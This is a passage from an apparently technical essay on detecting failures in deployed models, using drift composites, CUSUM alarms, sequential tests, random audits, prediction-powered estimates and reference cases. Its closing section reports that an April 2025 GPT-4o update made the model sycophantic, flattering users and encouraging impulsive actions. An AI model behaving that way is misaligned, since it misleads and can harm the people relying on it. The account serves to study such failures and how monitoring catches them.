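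Sanderink explains the result by arguing that markets can be stressed while the model works and calm while it fails. A comparison of eight periods between 2018 and 2024 supports the first claim. A rule that stopped trading when the VIX was high relative to its past year would have stopped in 2019 and in both halves of 2023. The ranker's average daily correlation in those periods was 0.122, 0.104 and 0.034, so all three stops would have been false alarms.

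The same comparison contains no failure that the VIX rule missed. The ranker failed in three of the eight periods, and the rule stopped trading in all three, including March to July 2024. Sanderink says the 2024 failure did not show up in volatility, but also reports that the VIX was, on average, at the 95th percentile of its past year during those months.

These percentiles are doubtful. The VIX was much lower in 2023 than in 2022, so it is unlikely to have averaged the 97th percentile of its past year in the first half of 2023. If the percentiles are wrong, the AUROC of 0.449 may be wrong too, because it uses them.

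Another result suggests that the VIX was related to the ranker's performance. Rankings made on days in the lowest third of VIX percentiles had a median correlation of 0.182 with later returns, compared with 0.071 in the highest third. The ranker was weaker when the VIX was high but usually still had some skill, so switching it off on those days would have discarded many useful rankings.

### A drift composite for the stock ranker

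Sanderink also built a drift signal specifically for the ranker. It combines three measures:

- how far the features have moved from their values over the past 252 trading days (40% of the weight)
- how far the distribution of the ranker's scores has moved from that of the past 60 days (30%)
- how strongly the stocks' recent returns move together (30%)

This composite weakly predicted whether a running average of the ranker's realised daily correlations would fall below its 30th percentile. The AUROC was 0.626 for a fall 5 trading days later, 0.637 for 10 days and 0.640 for 15 days.

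The composite gives less advance warning than it appears to. Outcomes are known only after a delay, so the running average 15 days from now will include only rankings made at least 5 days ago. The composite predicts that the outcome monitor will soon show bad results, but those results are for rankings that have already been made. Its AUROC for predicting whether today's ranking would do badly was only 0.517.

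Combining the composite with the outcome monitor produced a median gain in lead time of zero days when false alarms were held to 10%. Sanderink tried raising an alarm when either signal did, blending the two signals, and using different thresholds for starting and ending an alarm. The first method increased the false-alarm rate from 11.2% to 18.0%.

A likely reason is that many declines came without unusual drift. Of the 39 declines Sanderink identified, only 16 followed a 20-trading-day period in which average drift was above normal. A signal is above its average on roughly half of all days, so 16 out of 39 is no more than expected for randomly chosen dates.

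The composite's parts also changed in usefulness. For predicting declines 10 days ahead, feature drift's AUROC fell from 0.655 before 2024 to 0.543 afterwards, while score drift's rose from 0.504 to 0.650. Giving more weight to score drift and correlation would have improved the warnings in 2024, but someone choosing the weights in 2023 would have had reason to give them less.

### When models fail together

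Comparing two models is quick and needs no reference batch. It works well when a failure affects only one of them. For example, if a faulty data feed supplies only one model, their answers diverge. The comparison gives a false alarm when only the backup model gets worse, and it can miss a failure whose cause affects both models.

Disagreement between models can even fall when they fail together. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 2 × 10% × 90% = 18% of questions. Then a common shock makes both models wrong on 40% of questions and leaves their performance on the rest unchanged. Each model's error rate rises to 46%, but they disagree on only 0.6 × 18% = 10.8% of questions, so an operator watching for high disagreement would conclude that the models had improved.

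In the stock study, disagreement between the ranker and a second, separately trained ranker predicted declines no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.512, 0.497 and 0.490 at 5, 10 and 15 trading days ahead. The second ranker also did poorly in the holdout, with a median daily correlation of 0.033. The two used similar information about the same stocks, so a change in how that information relates to returns could mislead both.

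Even language models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, pairs of the 71 models tested did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

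Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion about capable models, using a measure that also accounts for the models' probabilities.

Not all of this agreement arises because the models are similar. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would choose the same ones more often than by chance. Errors in the answer key would also increase the measured agreement on wrong answers, especially among accurate models, which would all give the true answer and be marked wrong. But the cause hardly matters for a disagreement monitor, because the models give the same answer either way.

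More recent results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) show the same pattern. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is for groups of failing models, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures for pairs. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote was often still wrong.

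Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one test and on 6 of 200 harder questions in another, about 3% each time. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted a far lower rate, and the gap remained when the group contained only one model per company. The paper compares this with models of credit risk, which can fit ordinary losses and still underestimate the chance that many borrowers default together. The size of the gap is uncertain because all the models failed together on only 16 questions in the first test and 6 in the second.

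Forecasting questions need a different measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast probabilities of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. Correlations this high don't require similar reasoning, because the models' errors on each question include the same outcome. If the outcomes were coin flips and two models chose their probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.8. The reported correlations do show that the models often err in the same direction on the same questions, which is the risk for someone relying on several of them, but they don't show why.

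All these studies measure whether models get the same questions wrong, whereas a shared failure affects a whole period. But if a shock brings in more questions of a kind that all the models get wrong, they will all get worse at once. A benchmark can therefore reveal weaknesses that models share, but not how often such shocks occur.

Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, they gave 9.0 per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups. The largest reduction, 4.3 per 100, was on the difficult Humanity's Last Exam. There, the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per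 100 without a majority answer and gave 1.2 fewer correct ones. Much of the reduction therefore came from models failing to agree, which is useful only if someone can deal with the unanswered questions.

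## Monitoring realised outcomes and the delay before detection

Once outcomes are known, a team can measure its model's performance directly, even after a failure that left the inputs unchanged. But outcomes take time to arrive, and daily results vary so much by chance that a team may need months of data to recognise a decline.

### The matured-outcome monitor

Sanderink built such a monitor for the stock ranker in three steps:

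1. For each past day, compute the daily rank correlation between the ranker's scores and the stocks' returns over the next 20 trading days.
2. Use a day's correlation only after its 20 days have ended.
3. Take an exponentially weighted average, in which a day's weight halves with every 30 trading days of age.

The average follows a simple rule:

new average = 0.977 × old average + 0.023 × newest matured correlation

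If the average is 0.09 and the newest correlation is −0.20, the average falls to 0.083. One unlucky day therefore has little effect, but a real decline also takes a long time to show. If all rankings from some day onwards have a correlation of 0.017 instead of 0.09, as in the 2024 break, the average stays at 0.09 for the first 20 trading days because none of the affected rankings has matured. It then takes another 30 trading days to fall halfway to 0.017, so after ten weeks it is still about 0.053.

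The average is also noisy. Daily correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.2 and their swings last for weeks, so the average has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is as large as the whole fall in 2024.

Sanderink's full health index adds the drift composite and the disagreement between two rankers. It expresses each signal in standard deviations from its own past average and combines them:

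index = *s*(outcomes − 0.3 × drift − 0.3 × disagreement)

Here *s* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If outcomes are one standard deviation below normal, drift is one standard deviation above normal, and disagreement is normal, the sum is −1.3 and the index is 0.21.

The live trial in April 2026 shows the delay. In the first week after a broad US tariff announcement, the rankings had a correlation of −0.604 with the returns that followed. A rescaled version of the index was still 0.330 that week and fell to 0.247 a week later, when the result had entered the average.

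### What an AUROC of 0.72 measures

The outcome average alone had an AUROC of 0.715 for telling good days from bad ones, and the full index, which also includes drift and disagreement, reached 0.721. Both 95% intervals run from roughly 0.67 to 0.77, so drift and disagreement added nothing measurable.

Both did better than market volatility, but the comparison gives the outcome monitor an advantage. The label is whether the latest matured correlation is positive, and the monitor averages the same series. Because the 20-day outcomes overlap, consecutive daily values have a correlation of about 0.87, so after a run of positive values another is likely whatever the ranker's current state. Sanderink therefore describes the AUROC as largely a measure of persistence rather than evidence of forecasting skill.

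When the label was the quality of the same day's ranking, the full index had an AUROC of only 0.523. Even a perfect detector of the 2024 break would have scored only about 0.53 over these 2,218 days, so the low score doesn't prove that the monitor is useless. The matured label makes the task too easy and the same-day label is too noisy, so neither AUROC shows how well the monitor detects a real failure.

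### Partial outcomes and the CUSUM

A team can monitor early outcomes instead of waiting for the full one. For example, a lender can count missed first payments long before it knows which loans will default. Sanderink similarly correlates the ranker's scores with the returns over the first 5 trading days, which are available 15 days before the 20-day returns.

Partial outcomes provide the same information sooner. If the ranker's skill is spread evenly over the 20 days, a 5-day correlation is on average half as large as a 20-day one, because the predictable part of a return grows in proportion to time, while the noise grows only with its square root. Each 5-day window then has a quarter of the squared signal, but four of them fit into 20 days, which makes up for the weaker signal in each. If the ranker's predictions come true mainly after the first week, partial outcomes are a poor guide to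 its skill.

To turn the daily partial correlations into an alarm, Sanderink smooths them with a half-life of 10 days and uses a CUSUM, the running total introduced earlier. Its recursion is:

*C*(*t*) = max(0, *C*(*t* − 1) + *μ* − *x*(*t*) − *κ*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the newest partial correlation, *μ* is its normal level, and *κ* is an allowance for ordinary noise, which Sanderink sets to half a standard deviation. The total grows when *x*(*t*) is more than *κ* below *μ* and shrinks otherwise, but never goes below zero.

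For illustration, let the normal level be 0.08, the allowance 0.05 and the alarm threshold 0.30:

| Day | Partial correlation | Change in total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.05 | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −0.10 | +0.13 | 0.18 |
| 5 | −0.04 | +0.07 | 0.25 |
| 6 | −0.06 | +0.09 | 0.34 (alarm) |

None of these days is unusual by itself, because chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.11, but several weak results close together trigger the alarm.

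Sanderink used declines in the ranker's performance to compare this monitor with the matured-outcome average. A decline begins when the five-day average of the daily rank correlation falls below its 30th percentile in the data up to 2023 and stays there for at least three days.

| | Partial outcomes with CUSUM | Matured-outcome average |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for declines | 0.796 | 0.714 |
| False-alarm rate | 9.9% | 8.6% |
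| "Concept-shift" declines caught, out of 21 | 10 | 5 |
| AUROC in the holdout | 0.775 | 0.685 |

The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC runs from 0.030 to 0.132, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the declines that both monitors caught, the CUSUM raised its alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier. However, the CUSUM missed 11 of the 21 declines and the slower monitor caught only five, so that median is based on at most five cases.

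At most 15 days of the lead can come directly from using partial outcomes. The rest presumably comes from the shorter smoothing and the CUSUM, which a team could also apply to matured outcomes. The comparison doesn't separate these effects.

### The circular definition of a concept-shift decline

Sanderink used the drift composite to classify the 39 declines. The 16 that followed above-normal drift count as visible in the inputs, and the other 23 count as concept shift. Of those 23, 21 are in the data up to 2023.

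One of the comparisons is partly circular, because a decline counts as concept shift only if the drift composite was low beforehand. The composite was therefore almost certain to do poorly on these declines, where its AUROC was 0.393, compared with 0.760 for the CUSUM. Sanderink acknowledges the problem and suggests a cleaner division based only on changes in the model's input features.

The comparison between the two outcome monitors still holds, because Sanderink dated the declines from realised correlations and used neither monitor to classify them. The label "concept shift" is less certain, because the inputs could have changed even though drift was slightly below its average, and the composite could have missed a change it doesn't measure.

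The partial outcomes also overlap with the declines, because the first 5 days of returns are part of the 20-day returns that define a decline. If daily returns are independent, a stock's 5-day return has a correlation of 0.5 with its 20-day return. The AUROC of 0.796 therefore measures how soon the monitor detects a decline in progress, not whether it can predict one. The overlap isn't a flaw in a monitor meant to give an early view of the outcome.

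### How long a drop takes to show

Sanderink also calculates how long outcomes take to reveal a lasting loss of skill. Suppose the ranker's average correlation drops by Δ and stays at the new level. A team averages the correlations of *D* matured days and compares the drop with the noise in that average:

1. With *N* stocks, one day's correlation has a variance of *v*/*N*, where *v* is close to 1.
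2. If the days were independent, the average over *D* days would have a variance of *v*/(*N* × *D*).
3. Neighbouring days have a correlation of *φ*, days two apart *φ*², and so on. Over many days, this multiplies the variance by 1 + 2(*φ* + *φ*² + …), which equals (1 + *φ*)/(1 − *φ*).
4. The drop stands out when it equals *z* standard deviations of the average, so Δ² = *z*² *v* (1 + *φ*) / (*N* *D* (1 − *φ*)).

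Solving for *D* gives the delay:

*D* = *z*² *v* (1 + *φ*) / (*N* Δ² (1 − *φ*))

For the stock ranker, Sanderink uses *z* = 2, *v* = 0.996, 86 stocks, an autocorrelation *φ* of 0.847 and a drop of 0.028:

*D* = 4 × 0.996 × 1.847 / (86 × 0.028² × 0.153) ≈ 713 trading days

Unrounded inputs give 722 days. Either way, the delay is almost three years, plus the 20 days before the first affected ranking matures. Autocorrelation multiplies the delay by 12, so it would be about 60 days if days were independent.

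Detection time is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so a drop twice as large takes a quarter of the time to detect. The formula assumes a daily variance of 0.0116, about what chance alone would produce. The variance in the ranker's record is three times as large, so the last column below uses that value instead.

| Drop in average correlation | Trading days by the formula | With three times the variance |
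|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 713 | about 2,140 |
| 0.05 | 224 | about 670 |
| 0.073 (the 2024 break) | 105 | about 315 |
| 0.137 | 30 | about 90 |

The ranker's correlation would have to drop by about 0.137 for the failure to show within 30 days. Its normal correlation is only 0.09, so the correlation would have to become negative, with the ranker tending to put stocks in the wrong order. With the larger variance, even the 2024 break would take longer to confirm than the 284 trading days of the holdout.

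An alarm can come earlier or later than this by chance, although Sanderink calls it a minimum delay. After *D* days, the measured drop is as likely to be below the two-standard-deviation line as above it, so a team has only an even chance of noticing the decline. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as long.

A ranking of 2,070 stocks would show the drop of 0.028 within 30 days, according to the formula. A movement shared by all stocks doesn't change their order, so ranking more stocks can speed up detection even though they may add little to a pooled uncertainty score. But adding more chip makers will not remove variance that comes from chip makers moving together.

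Sanderink also reports that combining several signals halfway through the 20 days shortens the delay to about 100 days. But that calculation leaves out the autocorrelation factor, and the simple formula without it gives about 60 days. The figures are therefore no evidence that combining the signals helps.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier if the variance of its daily error rate replaces *v*/*N*. If the days are independent, a rise of 5 percentage points in the long-run error rate can be detected within two days in world A, where the daily rate has a variance of 0.0009. The same rise takes about 37 days to detect in world B, where the variance is 0.0232.

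A monitor limited to a model's inputs and outcomes can detect strict concept shift only through the outcomes, but these delays mean that outcomes may not be enough. A team may act on years of worse predictions before it confirms a small loss of skill.

### Why the CUSUM can be faster than the formula

The delay of 713 days is consistent with the finding that one monitor gives its alarms weeks earlier than another, because the two results concern different events.

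The formula describes a small, permanent loss of skill. Sanderink's declines are larger, and some may involve no loss of the ranker's skill. About a third of the days before 2024 had a negative correlation, so the 30th percentile, which marks a decline, is probably close to zero, about 0.09 below the median. By the formula, a lasting drop of that size takes about 70 days to confirm. But a decline needs only a short run of poor results, which can happen by chance. The CUSUM can respond to such a run without identifying its cause.

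The 25-day lead is also relative to the slower monitor, so it doesn't show how long after the start of a decline the alarm came.

An operator can therefore tell from outcomes within weeks that recent rankings have done badly, but establishing that the ranker has become slightly worse takes far longer. Reducing positions after every CUSUM alarm will sometimes be a reaction to bad luck, but an operator who waits for proof of lost skill will usually act too late.

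### Tests for continuous checking

The delay formula assumes a single check after *D* days. A team that checks after every new outcome gets more false alarms, because each check is another chance for random variation to push the result past the alarm threshold. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks of a growing sample raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and unlimited checks make a false alarm practically certain.

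In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a test that keeps its false-alarm rate however often a team checks. It has three steps:

1. Use labelled data from before deployment to compute an upper bound on the model's normal error rate.
2. As outcomes arrive, compute a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. This bound is wide enough to hold at all times together with high probability.
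3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

For example, suppose a model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled cases. Adding a margin of 2.5 percentage points for sampling error and a tolerance of 5 points gives a threshold of 17.5%, and the alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds it. If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee still holds when outcomes arrive late, but the alarm is delayed.

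The test doesn't raise an alarm for changes that don't harm the model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits and then altered the digits in several ways. The test consistently raised an alarm only when they moved the digits. This reduced the network's accuracy the most, though to a person it may look like the mildest change.

A long period of low error can delay the alarm, because the test uses the average error since deployment. If the error rate is 10% for 900 days and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 540 days to reach 17.5%. One remedy is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any test detects a failure. This limits how often false alarms occur, but no longer limits the chance of ever having one. With tests at level *δ*, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 1/*δ* days. This bound is 20 days at the 5% level, so a team that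 wants a bound of at least 1,000 days has to run each test at the 0.1% level.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) offers both kinds of guarantee with one method, which combines evidence from every possible starting date. If the weights on these dates add up to at most 1, a threshold of 20 keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm at 5%. If every date can have a weight of 1, a threshold of 1,000 gives an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm.

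That method looks for any change in the data. It measures how unusual each new observation is compared with earlier ones and accumulates evidence that their order matters. *WATCH* (Prinster and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of test by giving observations different weights, so a team can test more general assumptions than exchangeability. Like tests for input drift, both methods can react to harmless changes unless the tested quantity measures the model's error.

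The delay in these tests also depends on the size of the failure. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that their detector's expected delay is shorter when the model's average loss rises more.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports detection delays for a monitor that receives one true label per step. Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs until a classifier's average error crossed the acceptable limit at step 600. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raised its alarm at about step 800. For a language model answering questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 530. Adding machine-generated labels for other inputs brought the alarms forward to about steps 760 and 500. The experiments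 generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have made these delays longer.

An alarm based on a lower bound requires evidence of harm. A team could instead switch the model off whenever it cannot show that the error rate is acceptable. However, *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points out that a wide upper bound can trigger such a switch even when the true risk is safe. The bound is always wide when there are few outcomes.

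### Dependence weakens the guarantees

Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the error rate to change over time, but assume that the observations are independent. Shared failures make this assumption hard to satisfy. In world B, there is a 35% chance that ten days include no bad day. A team that takes its 1,000 labelled predictions from ten days without a bad one would estimate the normal error rate at 5% instead of 10%, and the sampling margin would be too small to cover the difference.

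Treating each day's average error as one observation helps if the days are independent, but the labelled data then have to cover many days.

The stock ranker's outcomes also overlap. A team could use only every 20th ranking, so that no two share returns, but this leaves about 13 observations a year. Running the test on every day's ranking would raise alarms sooner, but the test's limit on false alarms would no longer be valid.

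### Separating a common shock from a loss of skill

A rise in errors doesn't show what needs repair. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studies models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance, and early repayments can rise across the whole portfolio. The model then predicts too few early repayments, but may still correctly rank the loans by how likely they are to be repaid early.

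Xu separates these problems by describing the true log-odds of early repayment (the logarithm of the probability of repaying early divided by the probability of not doing so) as:

true log-odds = level + slope × model's log-odds

A refinancing wave that multiplies every loan's odds of early repayment by the same factor changes only the level. The slope falls when the model's scores become less strongly related to early repayment.

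To test the slope alone, Xu takes the number of early repayments in a month as given and looks only at which loans were repaid. Suppose exactly one of three loans is repaid early, and the model's log-odds for them are 0, 1 and 2. With a slope of 1, the chances that it was the first, second or third loan are 9%, 24% and 67%. With a slope of 0, each loan's chance is one in three. The level cancels out, so a wave that doubles every loan's odds of early repayment leaves these chances unchanged.

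The ratio between an outcome's two chances measures the evidence against the model. If the first loan is the one repaid, the ratio is 33% / 9%, or about 3.7 in favour of the slope of 0. If the third loan is the one repaid, the ratio is 0.5. Xu starts at 1, multiplies by each month's ratio, and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. If the slope has stayed at or above the acceptable minimum, the product is not expected to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. In the example, three months in a row with the first loan repaid would raise an alarm.

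Xu applied the method to US mortgages from Freddie Mac, with 20,000 loans in each monthly test. The holdout began in January 2016, and the monitor for the level gave its first alarm in January 2018, both for a model that Xu refitted every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The product for the slope never reached 20 for either model, so updating the predicted level was a more appropriate response than replacing the model.

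A separate test for any change in the slope, harmful or not, signalled a decline for the unchanged model in April 2018. This is consistent with the missing alarm, because the slope could fall and still stay above the acceptable minimum.

Xu's results are also a reason to interpret monthly AUROCs cautiously, because much of their movement can occur without any change in the slope. In simulations that kept each month's loans and number of early repayments but held the slope constant, the variance in AUROC was 78% of the variance in the refitted model's monthly AUROC from 2004 to 2015, and 70% in the holdout, though the intervals are wide (57–100% and 48–100%).

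The separation depends on how the shock affects the loans. If falling rates mainly lead borrowers with expensive mortgages to refinance, the slope can change as well. Xu also assumes that the loans' outcomes are independent once the month's level is fixed. A local housing boom that affects thousands of loans together would violate this assumption, so the one-in-20 limit on false alarms would no longer be guaranteed.

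## Obtaining true answers when outcomes are late or never arrive

A lender eventually learns which loans default, but a chatbot's developers seldom learn whether its explanation of a tax rule was correct. For language models and many other systems, someone has to collect the true answers. A team can have experts check a sample of the system's recent answers, or it can regularly test the system on questions with known answers.

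### Random audits

Suppose the team in world B checks ten of the model's 100 answers each day, chosen at random. Each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong on a good day and a 55% chance on a bad one. The binomial distribution gives the results for different alarm rules:

| Errors that trigger the alarm | Bad days caught | Good days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 99.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 or more | 97.3% | 1.2% |
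| 4 or more | 89.8% | 0.1% |

With the alarm set at three errors, the team can expect about 97 correct alarms, three missed bad days and ten false alarms in 1,000 days. No number of unchecked answers can replace the ten checks, because the inputs and outputs look the same on good and bad days. Ten checks would work just as well for a service with a million answers a day if it had the same good and bad days.

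Milder failures need much larger audits. With the error rate on good days still at 5%, the next table shows the smallest audit that catches at least 97% of bad days and raises false alarms on at most 1.2% of good days.

| Error rate on bad days | Checks needed per day | Errors that trigger the alarm | Bad days that ten checks would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 3 | 97% |
| 30% | 35 | 6 | 62% |
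| 20% | 74 | 9 | 32% |
| 10% | about 465 | 35 | 7% |

If the model's error rate on bad days is 10%, its 100 answers a day are too few for a reliable daily audit. Checking all of them, with an alarm at 11 or more errors, would catch only 42% of the bad days. The team can combine many days' audits in a sequential test if the bad conditions last for weeks, but not if they come and go daily.

Mistakes by the people who check the answers can also cause false alarms. If they wrongly mark 5% of correct answers as errors, the apparent error rate on good days nearly doubles, and the share of good days with a false alarm rises from 1.2% to 6.6%.

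An audit is possible only if someone can already determine the right answer. A second radiologist can check a scan right away, but no expert can yet say whether a stock ranking is correct. A team has to wait for full or partial outcomes to check forecasts like that.

### Why the sample must be random

It is tempting to check only the answers with high uncertainty scores, since they contain the most errors. This helps to correct individual mistakes, but it can hide a shared failure. Suppose a model is unsure of 20% of its answers and confident of the rest, and a fault then affects only the confident ones:

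| | Share of answers | Error rate before the fault | Error rate after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure answers | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Confident answers | 80% | 1% | 30% |
| All answers | 100% | 5% | 28% |

An audit of the unsure answers would find 21% of them wrong both before and after the fault. A random sample of all answers would show the error rate rising from 5% to 28%.

A team can still check unsure answers more often than confident ones if it samples at random within each group and weights each group's error rate by its share of all answers. For example, it could check 50 answers from each group and estimate the overall error rate as 0.2 × the unsure group's rate + 0.8 × the confident group's rate. Without the weights, the estimate before the fault would average 11% instead of 5%.

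User complaints are not a random sample either, because people complain only about errors they notice. A confident wrong answer about tax law may go unnoticed for years. Complaints can reveal a problem, but their number is a poor estimate of the error rate.

### Combining a few checked answers with many predictions

Expert checks are expensive, so a team may also use an automated checker, such as a second language model that marks answers as right or wrong. The automated checker can process every answer, but it may share the first model's mistakes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use such predictions without trusting them. Applied to an error rate, their method is:

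estimated error rate = share of unchecked answers that the automated checker marks wrong + correction

Among the answers that people have checked, the correction is the share that people find wrong minus the share that the automated checker marks wrong.

Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers on a bad day and the automated checker marks only 8% of them wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 56 errors, while the automated checker marks 9 of the same 100 wrong. The automated checker missed most of the errors, so we correct its 8% by adding the gap between the two rates on those 100 answers. The estimated error rate is 8% + (56% − 9%) = 55%.

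The method needs no assumption about the automated checker's accuracy. In its basic form, it does assume that:

- the checked and unchecked answers are independent draws from the same distribution
- the automated checker was developed without using either set of answers

The first assumption requires new human checks in every period. If the team reused last month's correction of, say, 2 percentage points, it would estimate today's error rate at 10% instead of 55%. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of distribution shift, but the team would have to know what kind of shift had occurred. The margin of error also applies only to the period the sample came from.

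The benefit depends on how well the automated checker predicts what people will find. Suppose the true error rate is 10% and the team has 100 checked and 10,000 unchecked answers. A useful automated checker catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly marks 5% of right ones. A useless one marks 10% of all answers wrong at random. The 95% margins of error are:

| Method | Useful automated checker | Useless automated checker |
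|---|---|---|
| Human checks alone | ±5.9 points | ±5.9 points |
| Basic prediction-powered estimate | ±5.0 points | ±8.3 points |
| Estimate with the best weight | ±4.3 points | ±5.9 points |

The second row shows that poor predictions make the basic method's estimate less precise than human checks alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by multiplying the automated checker's marks by a weight λ, in both the first term and the correction. A weight of 0 ignores the automated checker and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. In the example, the best weight for the useful automated checker is about 0.6, and this weight makes 100 human checks as informative as about 185.

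A common shock can reduce this benefit just when the team needs it. If the shock causes errors in both the model and the automated checker, the checker's marks become less informative and the margin of error grows, though the estimate remains right on average.

Zhang and colleagues turned the method into the monitor described in the previous section, which uses one true label and 15 machine-labelled inputs per step. The monitor's limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the quality of the machine labels. To keep the estimate unbiased, the monitor chooses each step's weight using only data from earlier steps.

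In their language-model test, the alarm based on true labels alone came about 250 steps late. Labels from the weakest labelling model shortened this delay by about 20 steps on average, and labels from the strongest, GPT-4.1, by about 80, which is still only about a third of the delay. In the photograph test, using the classifier's own confidence instead of a second model brought the alarm forward from about step 790 to 760. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm in that test.

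### Reference cases with known answers

A reference case is an input whose right answer the team already knows. A hospital could run the same 100 scans with confirmed diagnoses through its live system every morning. Reusing the same scans keeps the difficulty constant, whereas in a random audit it varies from day to day. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, even one changed output shows that the system has changed.

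Language models are harder to test this way because their answers can vary even when nobody has changed the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheap test for services that report the probabilities of tokens (words or parts of words). They send the letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities also fluctuate, so the researchers repeat the request, average the results and test whether the averages differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain.

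They compared the letter "x" with a more conventional set of reference cases, 100 algebra questions, on five small language models and 58 slightly altered versions of each. Using the letter gave an AUROC of 0.915 for telling altered versions from the originals, compared with 0.878 for the algebra questions. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the letter and $332 with the questions.

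Chauvin and colleagues also used the method on 189 live services from ten providers, checking them every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes at one provider, Fireworks, in a combined 4.1 years of monitoring. They couldn't tell whether the answers had become worse, because the prompt, the letter "x", has no right answer. A team could use a cheap test of this kind to decide when to run the more expensive questions.

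Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) covers services that return only text. Its method first records a model's responses, then looks for changes.

Reference cases can't reveal a change in the world, because their answers stay the same. Suppose Michigan's hospital had tested its sepsis alert every day on patients from 2019 whose diagnoses it knew. In April 2020, the model would have produced the same alerts for those patients, with the same accuracy, even though COVID-19 had changed what a fever meant in new patients.

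Stored answers can also become wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined questions whose answers change over time, drawn from five popular sets of factual questions. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of the stored answers to these questions, depending on the set, disagreed with current information. For example, one set still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" would be marked wrong. GPT-4o-mini's answer was up to date but contradicted the stored one on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the set. These figures are approximate because the automated search for current answers was right only about 90% of the time in a manual check.

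A team that runs both kinds of test can compare them:

| Random audit | Reference cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More errors | More errors | A fault in the model or its servers |
| More errors | No change | A change in the inputs or the right answers, or a fault that the reference cases don't trigger |
| No change | More errors | Outdated reference answers, or a fault on inputs that users rarely send |

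### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies' own accounts describe some of the best-documented shared failures of language models. These accounts cover only failures that someone eventually noticed, so they can't show how many went unnoticed.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The cause was in the model, so it could affect any conversation. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

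OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Results on the standard tests were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who trialled the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released it.

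OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

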